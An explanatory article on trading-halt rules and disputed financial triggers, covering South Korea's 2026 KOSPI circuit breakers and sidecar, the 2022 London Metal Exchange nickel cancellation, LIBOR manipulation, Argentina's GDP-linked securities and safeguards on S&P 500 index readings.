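A single reading at the threshold is enough to halt trading in the United States, but the Korean index has to stay at or below it for a full minute. This prevents a wrong share price that is corrected within seconds from stopping the market, though prices can fall further during that minute. The KOSPI was already down 8.52% when trading stopped at 9:03:33 a.m. on 6 November, according to Segye Ilbo's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커*. Under the one-minute rule, it must have been down at least 8% since 9:02:33.

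During a halt, the exchange accepts cancellations but no new orders. It then collects orders for ten minutes and matches them at a single price, so normal trading resumes about half an hour after it stopped. Trading in futures and options on shares stops too, as Segye Ilbo's *8%대 급락에 코스피 서킷브레이커* explains.

After an 8% fall, the index has to drop about 13% more from that level before the market closes for the day. Korean traders therefore had much less reason to fear being unable to trade until the next day than Chinese traders did in January 2016, when a further 2.1% fall was enough to close the market.

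### Eleven halts in nine months

| Halt | Date in 2026 | Trading stopped | Fall in the KOSPI at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March | — | At least 8% |
| 2 | 9 March | 10:31 a.m. | 8.1% |
| 3 | 8 June | 9:03 a.m. | 8.40% |
| 4 | 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | 8.07% |
| 5 | 26 June | About 12:10 p.m. | At least 8% |
| 6 | 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | At least 8% |
| 7 | 13 July | About 1:28 p.m. | At least 8% |
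| 8 | 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | 8.02% or 8.04% |
| 9 | 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | At least 8% |
| 10 | 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 8.00% |
| 11 | 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 8.52% |

News reports disagreed about how many halts there had been. In its English reports, Yonhap, South Korea's national news agency, counted the halt of 29 July as the eighth of the year (*Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, The Korea Times, 2026) and that of 6 November as the tenth (*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, The Korea Times, 2026). Korean-language newspapers had already counted 28 July as the eighth. *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’* (Lee Jeong-su, 2026) counted ten KOSPI halts up to 15 October, and Segye Ilbo counted 6 November as the eleventh.

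The all-time count shows that the KOSPI had eleven halts in 2026 up to 6 November. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *코스피 8% 폭락, 서킷브레이커 발동* counted the 9 March halt as the second of the year and the eighth ever, so six came before 2026. Segye Ilbo counted the 6 November halt as the seventeenth ever, and subtracting those six gives eleven. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Chứng khoán Hàn Quốc lao dốc* described the 15 October halt as the ninth of the year and the sixteenth ever, which cannot both be right, because the sixteenth ever would be the tenth of the year. The English reports probably missed one of the two halts on consecutive days in late July and carried the error forward. A later HeadTopics summary, *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동*, is machine-written and gets the year wrong, but it also gives eleven KOSPI halts up to 23 November, along with five on the KOSDAQ.

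The March halts followed the outbreak of war between the United States and Iran, according to the broadcaster SBS, and The Korea Times linked the 13 July halt to new strikes between the two countries. The Indian brokerage IIFL (2026) described broad selling on 7 July but did not name a cause. Several other halts began with falls in technology shares. The Korea Times reported that investors were taking profits on 26 June, and a month later they were worried about spending on artificial intelligence. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chipmakers with a large weight in the KOSPI, led many of the falls.

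Thailand's stock exchange also halted trading on 4 March, the day of Korea's first halt of the year. The halt began at 12:18 p.m., after the SET index had fallen 117.52 points, or 8.01%, MGR Online (2026) reported. It ran into the midday break, and trading resumed at the usual time in the afternoon. The exchange also asked brokers to suspend program trading until the close, a much longer restriction than Korea's sidecar.

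### Past the threshold by 0.06 points

Among the halts for which newspapers gave a precise reading, the reading on 15 October was the most open to dispute. The KOSPI had closed the day before at 6,008.81, so the 8% threshold was a fall of 480.70 points. When trading stopped, the index was down 480.76 points. It had passed the threshold by less than 0.06 points, about a thousandth of a percent of its value, and the rule required it to have stayed past the threshold for a minute.

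Foreign investors had sold a net 2.9 trillion won of KOSPI shares by early afternoon and kept selling after the halt. Anyone who wanted to sell during those 20 minutes had a motive to question the last few hundredths of a point. Lee Jeong-su does not mention anyone doing so, and neither does *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감* (Yoon, 2026), which was written after the close.

Two newspapers gave different readings for 28 July. NewsTomato reported a fall of 542.24 points, or 8.02%, at 10:13:43 a.m. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *코스피, 8% 폭락에 서킷브레이커* reported a fall of 543.49 points, or 8.04%, for the same second. Both reports imply a previous close of 6,755.75, which puts the 8% threshold at a fall of 540.46 points, and both figures exceed it. The papers may have taken index values from slightly different moments.

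The halt of 6 November may have come late because of pauses in single shares. According to another machine-written summary, HeadTopics' *코스피 5000선 붕괴*, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix paused for two minutes at the opening, and the KOSPI at first showed a fall of only about 2%. Once the two shares traded, the index's loss quickly passed 8%. CME had warned about this distortion in 2012. If the summary is right, someone who bought other shares during those two minutes could complain that the index understated the fall. But as with the late halt of 9 March 2020, that would be a dispute over the rule.

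The index sometimes kept falling after a halt. On 28 July it closed down 10.84%, far below the level at which trading had stopped. On 15 October it recovered slightly after the halt and closed down 7.57%.

### Five minutes without program orders

The sidecar is meant to stop a sudden move in futures from spreading to shares through program trading such as index arbitrage. The Brady Report recommended halting both markets together, but Korea's sidecar leaves both open and pauses only program orders.

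The sidecar takes effect on the KOSPI market when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, move 5% from their previous close and stay there for a minute. The exchange then suspends program sell orders after a fall, or program buy orders after a rise, for five minutes. Futures trading and individual investors' ordinary orders continue, as Lee Yeon-woo (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*.

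The KOSDAQ's version triggers only when KOSDAQ 150 futures move 6% and the KOSDAQ 150 index itself moves 3% in the same direction.

Korea introduced the sidecar in 1996 and has used the current thresholds since 2001, according to Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*. Im and HeadTopics give these counts:

| Period | KOSPI sidecars | KOSDAQ sidecars |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2008 | 26 | 19 |
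| 2026, to 23 September | 49 | 32 |
| 2026, to 25 November | 62 | 40 |

In the whole of 2025 the KOSPI had only three. Of the 62 in 2026, 33 followed falls and 29 followed rises.

A sidecar is a milder measure than a full halt, and on some days it took effect first. On 23 June it suspended program selling at 11:40 a.m., almost three hours before the circuit breaker stopped all trading. On 8 June the KOSPI fell so fast after the opening that the circuit breaker came first, halting trading at 9:03 a.m. The sidecar took effect at 9:34, just after normal trading had resumed.

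### Why the United States gave up its sidecar

The New York Stock Exchange had a sidecar from 1988 until 1999. Lee Yeon-woo writes that the United States scrapped it after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which buying and selling reveal what a share is worth. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* says instead that it was scrapped because it had done little to slow falling prices.

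Both explanations can be true. If delaying program orders interferes with prices without slowing a fall, there is little reason to keep doing it. The threshold shrank in the 1990s, which may also have made repeal easier, though neither article mentions this.

Korean critics often cite the American repeal, but it only partly supports their case. Korea's threshold is a percentage, so it does not shrink in relative terms when share prices rise. It was reached so often in 2026 because prices moved much more than in 2025. A percentage threshold would have fixed one fault of the American sidecar, but it would not answer the objection about price discovery, which applies equally to Korea.

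### What the critics say

The most concrete criticism is that program orders build up during a sidecar's five minutes and flood the market afterwards. After a full halt, a ten-minute auction matches waiting orders at a single price, but a sidecar ends without an auction because the rest of the market has been trading throughout. The JoongAng editorial concludes that the sidecar may amplify price swings instead of containing them.

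This is plausible, but neither the editorial nor Lee Yeon-woo's article gives figures for trading after a suspension. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing days when futures moved just over 5% with days when they moved just under 5%. With more than 100 sidecars in a year, they would have far more cases than the four American halts of March 2020.

A second complaint is that the 2001 threshold predates most high-speed trading. Im adds that a passing gap between futures and shares, or the effect of one large program trade, can trigger the sidecar just as a real threat to the market can. The KOSDAQ's second condition partly deals with this, because a move in futures alone does not trigger the sidecar there. Adding that condition to the KOSPI's sidecar would filter out some false alarms, but it would also delay the suspension until the shock had begun to reach share prices, which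 the sidecar is supposed to prevent.

Others object to how often sidecars occur. From 10 to 24 July, at least one of the two markets had a sidecar on every trading day. Seo Ji-yong (2026), a columnist for the news site Newsway, warned that investors will ignore an alarm that goes off every other day.

One remedy would be to tie the sidecar's threshold to recent price swings. If it were five times the average daily move over the previous month, an average move of 1% would give a threshold of 5%, and 2% would give 10%. The sidecar would then take effect less often in a turbulent year, but in a steep fall the circuit breaker would probably halt all trading at 8% before futures had fallen 10%.

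Critics also point out that sidecars on 28 and 29 July did not prevent full halts later the same day, and that investors may hurry to trade as futures approach a 5% move, a magnet effect. The incentive to hurry must be fairly weak, since the suspension lasts only five minutes and does not apply to most people's orders. In another Newsway column, Park Kyung-bo (2026) wrote that it was time to discuss abolishing the sidecar.

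All these disputes are about the rule, with some people objecting to the threshold and others to what the exchange does once futures reach it. Nobody in these articles claims that futures had moved less than 5%.

### What its defenders say

The Korea Exchange answered in July that the sidecar exists to keep shocks from passing between futures and shares (Park, 2026, *올해만 68번 울렸다*). The exchange did not want to abolish it for now but was willing to improve it if necessary.

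This is a good answer to the complaint about background noise, because a suspension of orders does not need to alarm anyone to work, so it can be as effective the sixtieth time as the first. It also weakens the argument from 28 and 29 July, because a measure that only delays program orders cannot be expected to stop other traders from selling. But the exchange still has to show that the sidecar keeps shocks in the futures market from spreading. The fact that most sidecars were not followed by a full halt is weak evidence, because many falls of 5% would have stopped short of 8% anyway.

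Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, thought the critics were reacting to an unavoidable correction in an overheated market. "No one said anything when the market was rising abnormally," he told Lee Yeon-woo. The sidecar had been holding back program buying for months, and by 8 June it had taken effect 11 times on rises and 11 times on falls. Shin may well be right about why people began to complain, but that does not settle whether orders pile up, which could also happen after a rise.

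Hong Kong offers a middle way. If a trade in a major share would be too far from the share's price five minutes earlier, the share can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. Orders can still be matched, so fewer should pile up, but the rule limits moves in single shares and does not specifically address selling that spreads from futures.

### Restrictions on funds, but the same thresholds

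The Korean authorities acted first on what people could buy. The JoongAng editorial blamed part of the turmoil on single-stock leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of one company's daily return. Such a fund has to sell after a fall to maintain that multiple. Suppose investors put 100 million won into a fund that offers twice the daily return, so it holds exposure to 200 million won of shares. If the share price falls 10%, the exposure drops to 180 million and the investors' money to 80 million. Twice 80 million is 160 million, so the fund must sell 20 million won of exposure. Portfolio insurers sold into a falling market in much the same way in 1987.

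Regulators set an earlier date, 31 July, for tougher requirements on investing in these funds, including higher minimum deposits. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, said they were also considering limits on how much each person could invest.

The editorial called the original approval of these funds a policy mistake, made largely to stabilise the exchange rate, and said the government should establish who was responsible. This dispute is over a decision that officials made after weighing several aims, and no published figure could show that they had been right. The editorial also questioned whether the sidecar rule still made sense, but it did not accuse anyone of applying it wrongly.

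On 1 October the Korea Exchange held a forum on market management. Its head of market surveillance, Kim Hong-sik, said its methods needed checking and improving, but the session on market rules dealt with [alerts about single shares], as Yang (2026) reported in *거래소, '2026 건전증시포럼' 개최*. After the halt of 15 October, financial authorities held an emergency meeting and promised to stabilise the market.

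On 23 November, the sidecar's threshold was still a 5% move in futures lasting one minute, and the exchange suspended program selling at 11:33 a.m., according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi triggers second straight sell-side curb*. The next morning, a jump in futures triggered the year's 100th sidecar, this time on buy orders, and the 101st followed on the KOSDAQ 22 minutes later (Hong, 2026, *벌써 101번째 사이드카*). On 25 November, futures fell 5% again, and the exchange suspended program selling on the KOSPI for the 33rd time that year.

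## Three disputed cases: nickel trading, LIBOR and Argentina's growth-linked securities

People in South Korea argued about the sidecar rule, but not about how far futures had moved. Three other financial arrangements ended in lawsuits or large fines, and each lacked a feature that circuit breakers have. In March 2022, London Metal Exchange executives used their own judgment instead of a preset threshold to decide when to stop nickel trading and which trades to cancel. LIBOR, once the most widely used interest rate in the world, was based on estimates from banks that could profit from its level. Argentina owed investors extra money if its economy grew fast enough, and its own government calculated the growth.

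### Nickel: executives decide when to stop

In early March 2022 a tonne of nickel for delivery in three months cost between about $27,000 and $29,000. On 8 March the price briefly passed $101,000. The Court of Appeal's judgment by Lord Justice Males (2024), in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*, gives the sequence, in London time:

| Time in March 2022 | Price per tonne | What the exchange did |
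|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 March, close | $28,919 | Its clearing house had called for a record $2.6 billion in margin |
| Monday 7 March, close | $48,078 | Its clearing house had called for another $7.05 billion |
| Tuesday 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | About $60,000 | Trading staff suspended the price bands |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Trading continued |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | It suspended nickel trading |
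| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | It cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight |

Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every contract, so it collects margin, a deposit that grows with a trader's losses. A firm that was short 1,000 tonnes from Friday's close had lost about $19 million by Monday's close, and would have lost $51 million at a price of $80,000 a tonne. The result was a short squeeze, in which firms that could not or would not pay more margin had to buy nickel to close their positions, raising the price for the others.

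The exchange's rule allowed it to halt trading after "a significant price movement during a short period", but did not specify a percentage or a number of minutes. Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, so had to judge whether the market had become disorderly. He asked whether the price had lost its connection with the value of physical nickel, with nothing in the news to explain it.

On Monday the price rose 69%, almost five times the next largest one-day move in 20 years, but he considered the market orderly. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and buyers had reason to fear that sanctions would reduce the supply of nickel. On Tuesday he woke at about 5:30 a.m., found nothing new that could explain a doubling, and by about 5:50 had concluded that the market was disorderly.

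A reasonable argument for this kind of discretion is that a fixed threshold halts trading whether the cause is a squeeze or a real shortage, and a halt during a shortage stops people from finding out what nickel is now worth. But Chamberlain had little time to tell the two apart. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that the exchange later commissioned to review the events, found that traders had begun covering short positions on 4 March, so the squeeze was probably already part of Monday's rise.

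### Which trades to cancel

After halting trading, the exchange still had to decide what to do about the trades already made that morning. At prices around $80,000, its members would have had to provide $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00 a.m., and managers expected at least five members to default. LME Clear would then have had to take over their short positions and eventually buy nickel to close them. That could have raised the price again and caused more defaults, which Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, called a "death spiral".

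At a meeting that began at 9:00, the executives discussed four options:

- They could let the trades stand and calculate margin from the new prices. This would have led to the $19.75 billion call.
- They could let the trades stand but calculate margin from Monday's close. The extra call would have been far smaller, $570 million according to the Court of Appeal and $750 million according to the High Court.
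- They could let the trades stand but change their prices. This would have bound people to bargains they had never agreed to.
- They could cancel the trades.

Elliott, an investment group that had sold nickel at the high prices, later argued for the second option. Farnham had rejected it because LME Clear would have guaranteed trades at up to $100,000 a tonne while holding deposits based on a price of $48,078. If a buyer at $100,000 had defaulted, the deposit might not have covered what LME Clear owed the seller.

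The only option left was to cancel trades, and the executives had to decide how far back to go. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had stopped being orderly. Chamberlain chose Monday's close because it was the last time he was confident that trading had been orderly, so the exchange cancelled every trade from midnight onward. Jane Street, a trading firm, had made its first trade of the day at 1:37 a.m., more than three hours before the price reached about $60,000. The exchange cancelled that trade along with those made near the peak.

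The share exchanges had faced the same problem in 2010, when they chose a 60% cut-off after the market had closed. They at least cancelled trades based on price, whereas the metal exchange considered only when the trades took place.

### What the courts decided

The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion. Elliott claimed $456 million in lost profits and Jane Street about $15 million. The High Court rejected both claims in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023). Jane Street did not appeal, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024.

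The parties in the nickel case agreed on the price of nickel but disagreed about the meaning of "disorderly", a term that neither the legislation nor the exchange's rules defined. The exchange relied partly on guidance from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that prices in an orderly market should have a rational relationship to one another and to the underlying commodity. It also cited a Nasdaq definition under which excessive volatility without news can amount to disorder.

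The claimants' expert, Andrew Dodsworth, had once been the exchange's head of market operations. He proposed asking whether traders could reach the market, whether the system matched their orders properly and published the trades promptly, and whether there was evidence of errors or abuse. Under this test, a price could double in a few hours without the market becoming disorderly. The same prices could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the definition.

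The High Court did not accept Dodsworth's evidence on this point, partly because he cited no published guidance or past occasion on which anyone had used his test. The judges also observed that the exchange came close to saying that one knows disorder when one sees it, which lawyers call the "elephant test". But they did not have to decide which definition was best. They held that Chamberlain's approach was lawful because it was reasonable for a specialist body acting urgently.

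Males reached the same result as the High Court. He found the exchange's decision rational, and wrote that if these events did not amount to disorder, it was hard to see what would. But the High Court had given weight to Elliott and Jane Street's agreement to trade under the exchange's rules, and Males held that this consent did not lower the standard the exchange had to meet.

Elliott also complained that the exchange had never published a policy on when it would cancel trades. Males answered that exceptional circumstances are hard to define in advance, and that trying to do so might even be undesirable. This is sensible if the aim is to let an exchange deal with unforeseen emergencies, but it means that traders cannot tell from the rulebook whether a trade will stand.

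The law also protected the exchange from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless it had acted in bad faith, which Elliott did not allege, or had breached human rights. Elliott therefore argued that the exchange had breached its human rights by interfering with its possessions. The High Court held that Elliott's trades were not yet possessions, because they had not finished clearing. Males held that they were possessions, but that the exchange had not interfered with them, because they had always been subject to the power to cancel them.

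These rulings establish that the decision was lawful, not that it was the best one available. The High Court said that much of Dodsworth's evidence was criticism of the merits of the decisions and did little to show whether they were lawful. Neither judgment settles whether Chamberlain should have stopped the market on Monday, or at 5:50 on Tuesday.

### The price bands and the regulator's penalty

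The exchange did have automatic price bands, which rejected orders too far from recent prices, mainly to catch mistakes. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), one type of band triggered for nickel in the early hours of 7 March for the first time since its introduction in 2018. But traders could get an order through by telling staff it was intentional, and staff could change the bands or switch them off. Staff switched the bands off on 8 March, and Chamberlain did not know this when he cancelled the trades.

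The High Court concluded that this made no real difference to the price, because genuine trades would still have gone through after a short delay. The judges acknowledged that Oliver Wyman took a different view of the bands.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, also took a different view, finding that the exchange's failings had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. Only relatively junior trading staff were on duty between 1:00 and 7:00 a.m., and their training covered only mistaken trades and faulty algorithms as causes of disorder. They accommodated the rising price instead of alerting senior managers.

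The Financial Conduct Authority fined the London Metal Exchange £9,245,900 in March 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *FCA imposes £9.2 million fine on London Metal Exchange for market disorder* (2025). The fine would have been £13.2 million without a discount for settling early. In a response reproduced in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, the exchange accepted that problems with its systems had made the nickel price rise more quickly.

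The FCA's finding is more convincing than the High Court's on this narrow point. A delay matters when a price is rising by thousands of dollars in minutes, and repeated calls from traders could have given staff a reason to wake a manager. The court relied on the evidence before it, notably from the exchange's own chief operating officer, and the exchange later accepted the FCA's findings. But slowing a price rise does not necessarily stop it, and the exchange pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder.

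### A limit of 15%

Nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022. The exchange then introduced a daily limit of 15% from the previous day's closing price. This is a price limit like those on S&P 500 futures, so anyone who knows the last close can work out the highest permitted price.

Under such a limit, nickel could have risen from Friday's $28,919 to at most $33,257 on Monday and $38,245 on Tuesday. The firm that was short 1,000 tonnes would have lost about $9.3 million by then instead of $51 million, and the margin calls would have been much smaller. But the squeeze might still have continued for days. With the price stuck at the limit, firms that needed to buy could have found nobody willing to sell, and prices for contracts traded outside the exchange could have kept rising.

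Traders can still object that the 15% limit is too tight, or that it delays a justified price rise. Those objections are about the rule itself, so traders would no longer need to ask what a chief executive had thought when he looked at his phone before six in the morning.

### LIBOR: an average of what banks said

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It determined interest payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. LIBOR was a benchmark rather than a trigger, but like a trigger it depended on a published reading, and its history shows what can happen when the people who supply the reading have a stake in it.

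The calculation itself was simple. For most of the period in which regulators later found misconduct, it worked like this for the US dollar:

1. Each of 16 banks estimated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks shortly before 11:00 a.m. It did not have to have borrowed anything.
2. The calculator sorted the 16 estimates from lowest to highest.
3. It discarded the lowest four and the highest four.
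4. It averaged the other eight and published the result.

Discarding extreme estimates looks like good protection against a bank that lies, but it only limits the damage. Suppose the honest estimates are 3.00%, 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.15%. The calculator discards 3.00% to 3.03% and 3.12% to 3.15%, and the average of the rest is

(3.04 + 3.05 + 3.06 + 3.07 + 3.08 + 3.09 + 3.10 + 3.11) / 8 = 3.075%

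Now the bank whose honest estimate is 3.10% submits 2.95% instead. The calculator discards the false figure as one of the lowest four. But 3.10% has disappeared from the middle group, and 3.03%, which used to be among the lowest four, takes its place:

(3.03 + 3.04 + 3.05 + 3.06 + 3.07 + 3.08 + 3.09 + 3.11) / 8 = 3.06625%

One false estimate has lowered the rate by 0.00875 percentage points, even though the calculation excludes it. A bank that owes three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion of contracts saves about $219,000. Submitting 2% instead of 2.95% would not lower the rate any further. But if the bank at 3.09% also submits 2.95%, the published rate falls to 3.0575%, which doubles the reduction.

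### Fines, and the difficulty of proving a lie

In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million. Penalties in the United States brought the total to about £290 million. The regulator found that Barclays's derivatives traders had made at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. The staff who submitted the rates often took these requests into account.

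Barclays had another motive during the financial crisis. Each bank's estimate was public, so a high estimate suggested that other banks considered that bank a risky borrower. Managers told staff to submit lower rates to avoid that impression. In December 2012 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to authorities in three countries over its own manipulation of LIBOR, and other banks later paid large penalties.

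The messages between traders made it fairly easy to show that they had tried to influence the rate, but it was much harder to prove in a criminal court that a particular submission was false. Each bank submitted the rate at which it *could* borrow, and several answers might be honest. In 2022 a United States appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, because the prosecution had not shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

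In 2015, a British court sentenced Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, to 14 years in prison, which was later reduced to 11. The Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025. The trial judge had told the jury that a LIBOR submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided for itself whether the estimate was genuine, but also said that a properly instructed jury could have convicted him on the ample evidence available.

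These cases were disputes over the figures that went into the calculator, not over its arithmetic. More than ten years after the first fines, courts were still considering what would make one of those figures false.

### Rates taken from real loans

For a few years, regulators tried to keep LIBOR and police the banks more closely. The deeper problem was that banks had largely stopped making the loans whose interest rate LIBOR was meant to measure. Even an honest bank often had not taken a three-month loan recently, so it had to guess what it would pay for one.

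Most LIBOR rates based on bank estimates ended at the end of 2021, and the last main dollar rates followed in June 2023. In the United States, the usual replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. SOFR is the median interest rate on actual overnight loans backed by government bonds, weighted by the amount lent. Sterling contracts moved to SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from actual overnight loans made without collateral.

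Someone who wants to lower a rate based on actual loans has to arrange enough loans at low rates to make a difference in a very large market. Firms still report the transactions, so errors and fraud remain possible, but an auditor can check a report against the loan itself. That check is impossible when a bank estimates the rate on a loan it never took.

With the change, regulators got a rate based on actual transactions but gave up some of what people wanted to measure. LIBOR covered loans of up to a year and rose when people became worried about banks. An overnight rate covers only one night's borrowing and doesn't respond to those worries in the same way. SOFR in particular reflects little of the risk of lending to banks, because government bonds secure the loans.

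### Argentina: payment for growth

Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001. When it offered creditors new bonds in 2005, it added securities that would pay more if the economy did well. The government repeated the offer in 2010. These GDP-linked securities referred to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. A payment for any year depended on three conditions:

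1. Real GDP had to be above a level set in advance for that year, called the base case.
2. Real GDP had to have grown faster that year than the base case did.
3. Total payments so far had to be below a cap of 48 cents for each dollar or euro of the securities' face value.

If the year met all three conditions, investors shared an amount based on 5% of the difference between actual GDP and the base case. The government itself did the calculations for this rule, which looks as mechanical as a circuit breaker. INDEC, its statistics institute, calculated GDP, and the economy ministry worked out what the government owed.

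There were good reasons to distrust the figures. The government had intervened in INDEC, the national statistics agency, in 2007, and in February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its inflation and growth data. But the earlier distortion probably helped the investors, because real GDP is adjusted for inflation, and understating inflation overstates growth. Argentina paid out on the securities for several years of strong reported growth. A payer that controls a measure may therefore care more about its other uses than about saving money on one contract.

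### A new base year

Statisticians measure real GDP in the prices of a chosen base year, so that rising prices do not look like rising output. They replace the base year from time to time because the economy changes. If a country begins making many more phones and fewer shoes, old prices give these goods the wrong weights.

In March 2014 INDEC switched from 1993 prices to 2004 prices in calculating GDP. Its monthly indicator on the old base had suggested growth of about 4.9% in 2013, but the new series showed 3.0%. The securities paid out for 2013 only if growth exceeded the base case of 3.22%, so the government said it owed nothing for that year.

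The contract provided for a change of base year. It required multiplying the base case for a given year by the ratio of that year's actual GDP in the new prices to its actual GDP in the old prices. Whether investors were owed anything depended on how to apply this ratio.

Invented GDP levels, combined with the reported growth rates, make the effect clear:

| | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
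| Actual GDP, old prices | 130 | 136.37 | 4.9% |
| Actual GDP, new prices | 195 | 200.85 | 3.0% |
| Base case, old prices | 100 | 103.22 | 3.22% |
| Base case multiplied by 2012's fraction in both years | 150 | 154.83 | 3.22% |
| Base case multiplied by each year's own fraction | 150 | 152.03 | 1.35% |

The fraction for 2012 is 195 / 130, or 1.5. If it applies to both years, the base case still grows by 3.22%, so actual growth of 3.0% is too low to pass the test. But the fraction for 2013 is 200.85 / 136.37, or about 1.473. If each year has its own fraction, the base case grows by only 1.35%, and actual growth easily passes.

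The last row always gives the same answer as the old series. In symbols, the growth condition with a separate fraction for each year is

1 + new growth > (1 + base-case growth) × (1 + new growth) / (1 + old growth)

Growth measured in the new prices cancels out, leaving the requirement that growth measured in the old prices exceed base-case growth. The adjustment protects investors from a change of base year that lowers measured growth, but it also means that better statistics would not change whether this condition was met. Someone who thought the 2004 prices were more accurate could fairly call that a strange result. Investors could answer that they had bought a promise tied to a particular measure, and that the government should not be able to escape it by changing the measure.

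### The London judgment

Four investment funds, led by Palladian Partners, sued in London because English law governed the securities issued in euros. In April 2023 Mr Justice Picken ruled in their favour in the High Court. He ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion for the securities as a whole, including about €643 million for the four funds, plus interest. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2024.

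The Argentine dispute was strictly about the reading, because both sides accepted the threshold in the contract but disagreed about whether the economy had passed it. The contract's careful formula did not prevent this. It required 2013 GDP in both old and new prices, but INDEC, the statistics agency of the government that had to pay, had switched to the new base before publishing full 2013 national accounts on the old one.

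This mattered even if INDEC falsified nothing. A new base year was overdue, and 3.0% may well have been more accurate than 4.9%. But investors could not tell whether the change was a routine improvement in the statistics or was timed to avoid a payment. An outside body could have kept using the old method for the life of the securities, although it would still have needed Argentina's raw data. The parties waited until October 2024 for a final answer on whether the economy had grown fast enough in 2013 to trigger a payment.

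## Why an index reading is hard to fake and hard to dispute

A share index is much harder to falsify than a bank's estimate or a government's growth figure. That is part of the reason nobody seems to have asked a court whether the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, while investors in Argentina's securities needed a court to decide whether the economy had grown by more than 3.22%.

A manipulator can push an index past a threshold either by getting the publisher to send out a value that does not match actual share prices or by moving the prices themselves. Only the first method produces a false reading. If a manipulator drives share prices down until the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, the reading is correct and trading halts.

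### Safeguards against a false value

S&P Dow Jones Indices told the MWCB Working Group that it calculates the S&P 500 separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London. It compares the three results, and an alert goes off if they differ. If one centre fails, S&P can switch to another. Cboe relays the values on three feeds, and the securities information processor that monitors the index reads all of them.

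These arrangements protect against a broken machine or a cut cable. They are less useful against an error in the data or software that all three centres share, because all three would produce the same wrong answer.

S&P also changed the prices it uses after 24 August 2015, when shares fell steeply at the opening and many New York Stock Exchange shares opened late. Until then it took each share's price only from the exchange where the share was listed, so the index missed trades on other exchanges. It now uses consolidated prices, which cover trades on all exchanges. The working group thought this had probably made the index more accurate before the halts of March 2020.

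A wrong price in the public feed could still enter the index. On 3 June 2024, faulty price bands from the same processor that monitors the S&P 500 triggered mistaken trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to trade at about $185 instead of more than $600,000. The broker Interactive Brokers lost $48 million that day. Citadel Securities' *Enhancing Competition and Innovation in US Financial Markets* (2025) cites this loss along with other system failures at exchanges.

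Berkshire's Class B shares made up roughly 1.5% of the S&P 500. If their price had appeared to drop almost to zero, the index would have shown a false fall of about 1.5%, unless S&P's checks had caught the error. That would not halt trading on a calm day, but it could if the index were already down 5.6%.

A false value would be easy to expose. The exchanges record every trade, S&P publishes its method, and firms that trade index funds and futures calculate the index themselves all day. They might notice a discrepancy within seconds, but the market would already have halted.

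S&P also has little reason to falsify the index. It owes nobody money when the index falls 7%, whereas Argentina's government had to pay investors when growth was high. The working group did acknowledge that no regulator oversees the index.

A committee at S&P still has some discretion because it chooses the companies in the index. Markets Media reported that the committee recently consulted investors on how to treat very large companies, though their replies were not binding, and then left its criteria unchanged. The committee's choices determine which companies' falls will count in future. They do not change a reading that S&P has already published, whereas INDEC's new base year changed the growth figure for a year that was already over.

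### An hour without an index

The working group found one serious weakness. S&P had three data centres but "no completely independent backup", which made the index "a single point of failure". S&P replied that it intended to have a separate organisation also calculate the index. In March 2022 the SEC still described this as a commitment, and S&P does not appear to have announced since then that the second calculation exists.

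An outage in 2024 suggests that it did not exist by then, or that it could not fill the gap. On 30 May, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2024) said a failure at its parent company had affected the systems that calculate its indices. In a notice four days later, the company said the outage began at about 10:41 a.m. and real-time values were back by 11:51 a.m. (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2024).

NBC Los Angeles' *Index values for Dow, S&P 500 are working again after hourlong freeze* reported that shares kept trading normally, and Bloomberg Law's *Index Pricing Glitch Causes Minor Disruptions for US Equities* (2024) reported only minor disruption. But without new index values, the processor could not check whether the index had crossed a threshold. If share prices had collapsed during those 70 minutes, officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to stop trading.

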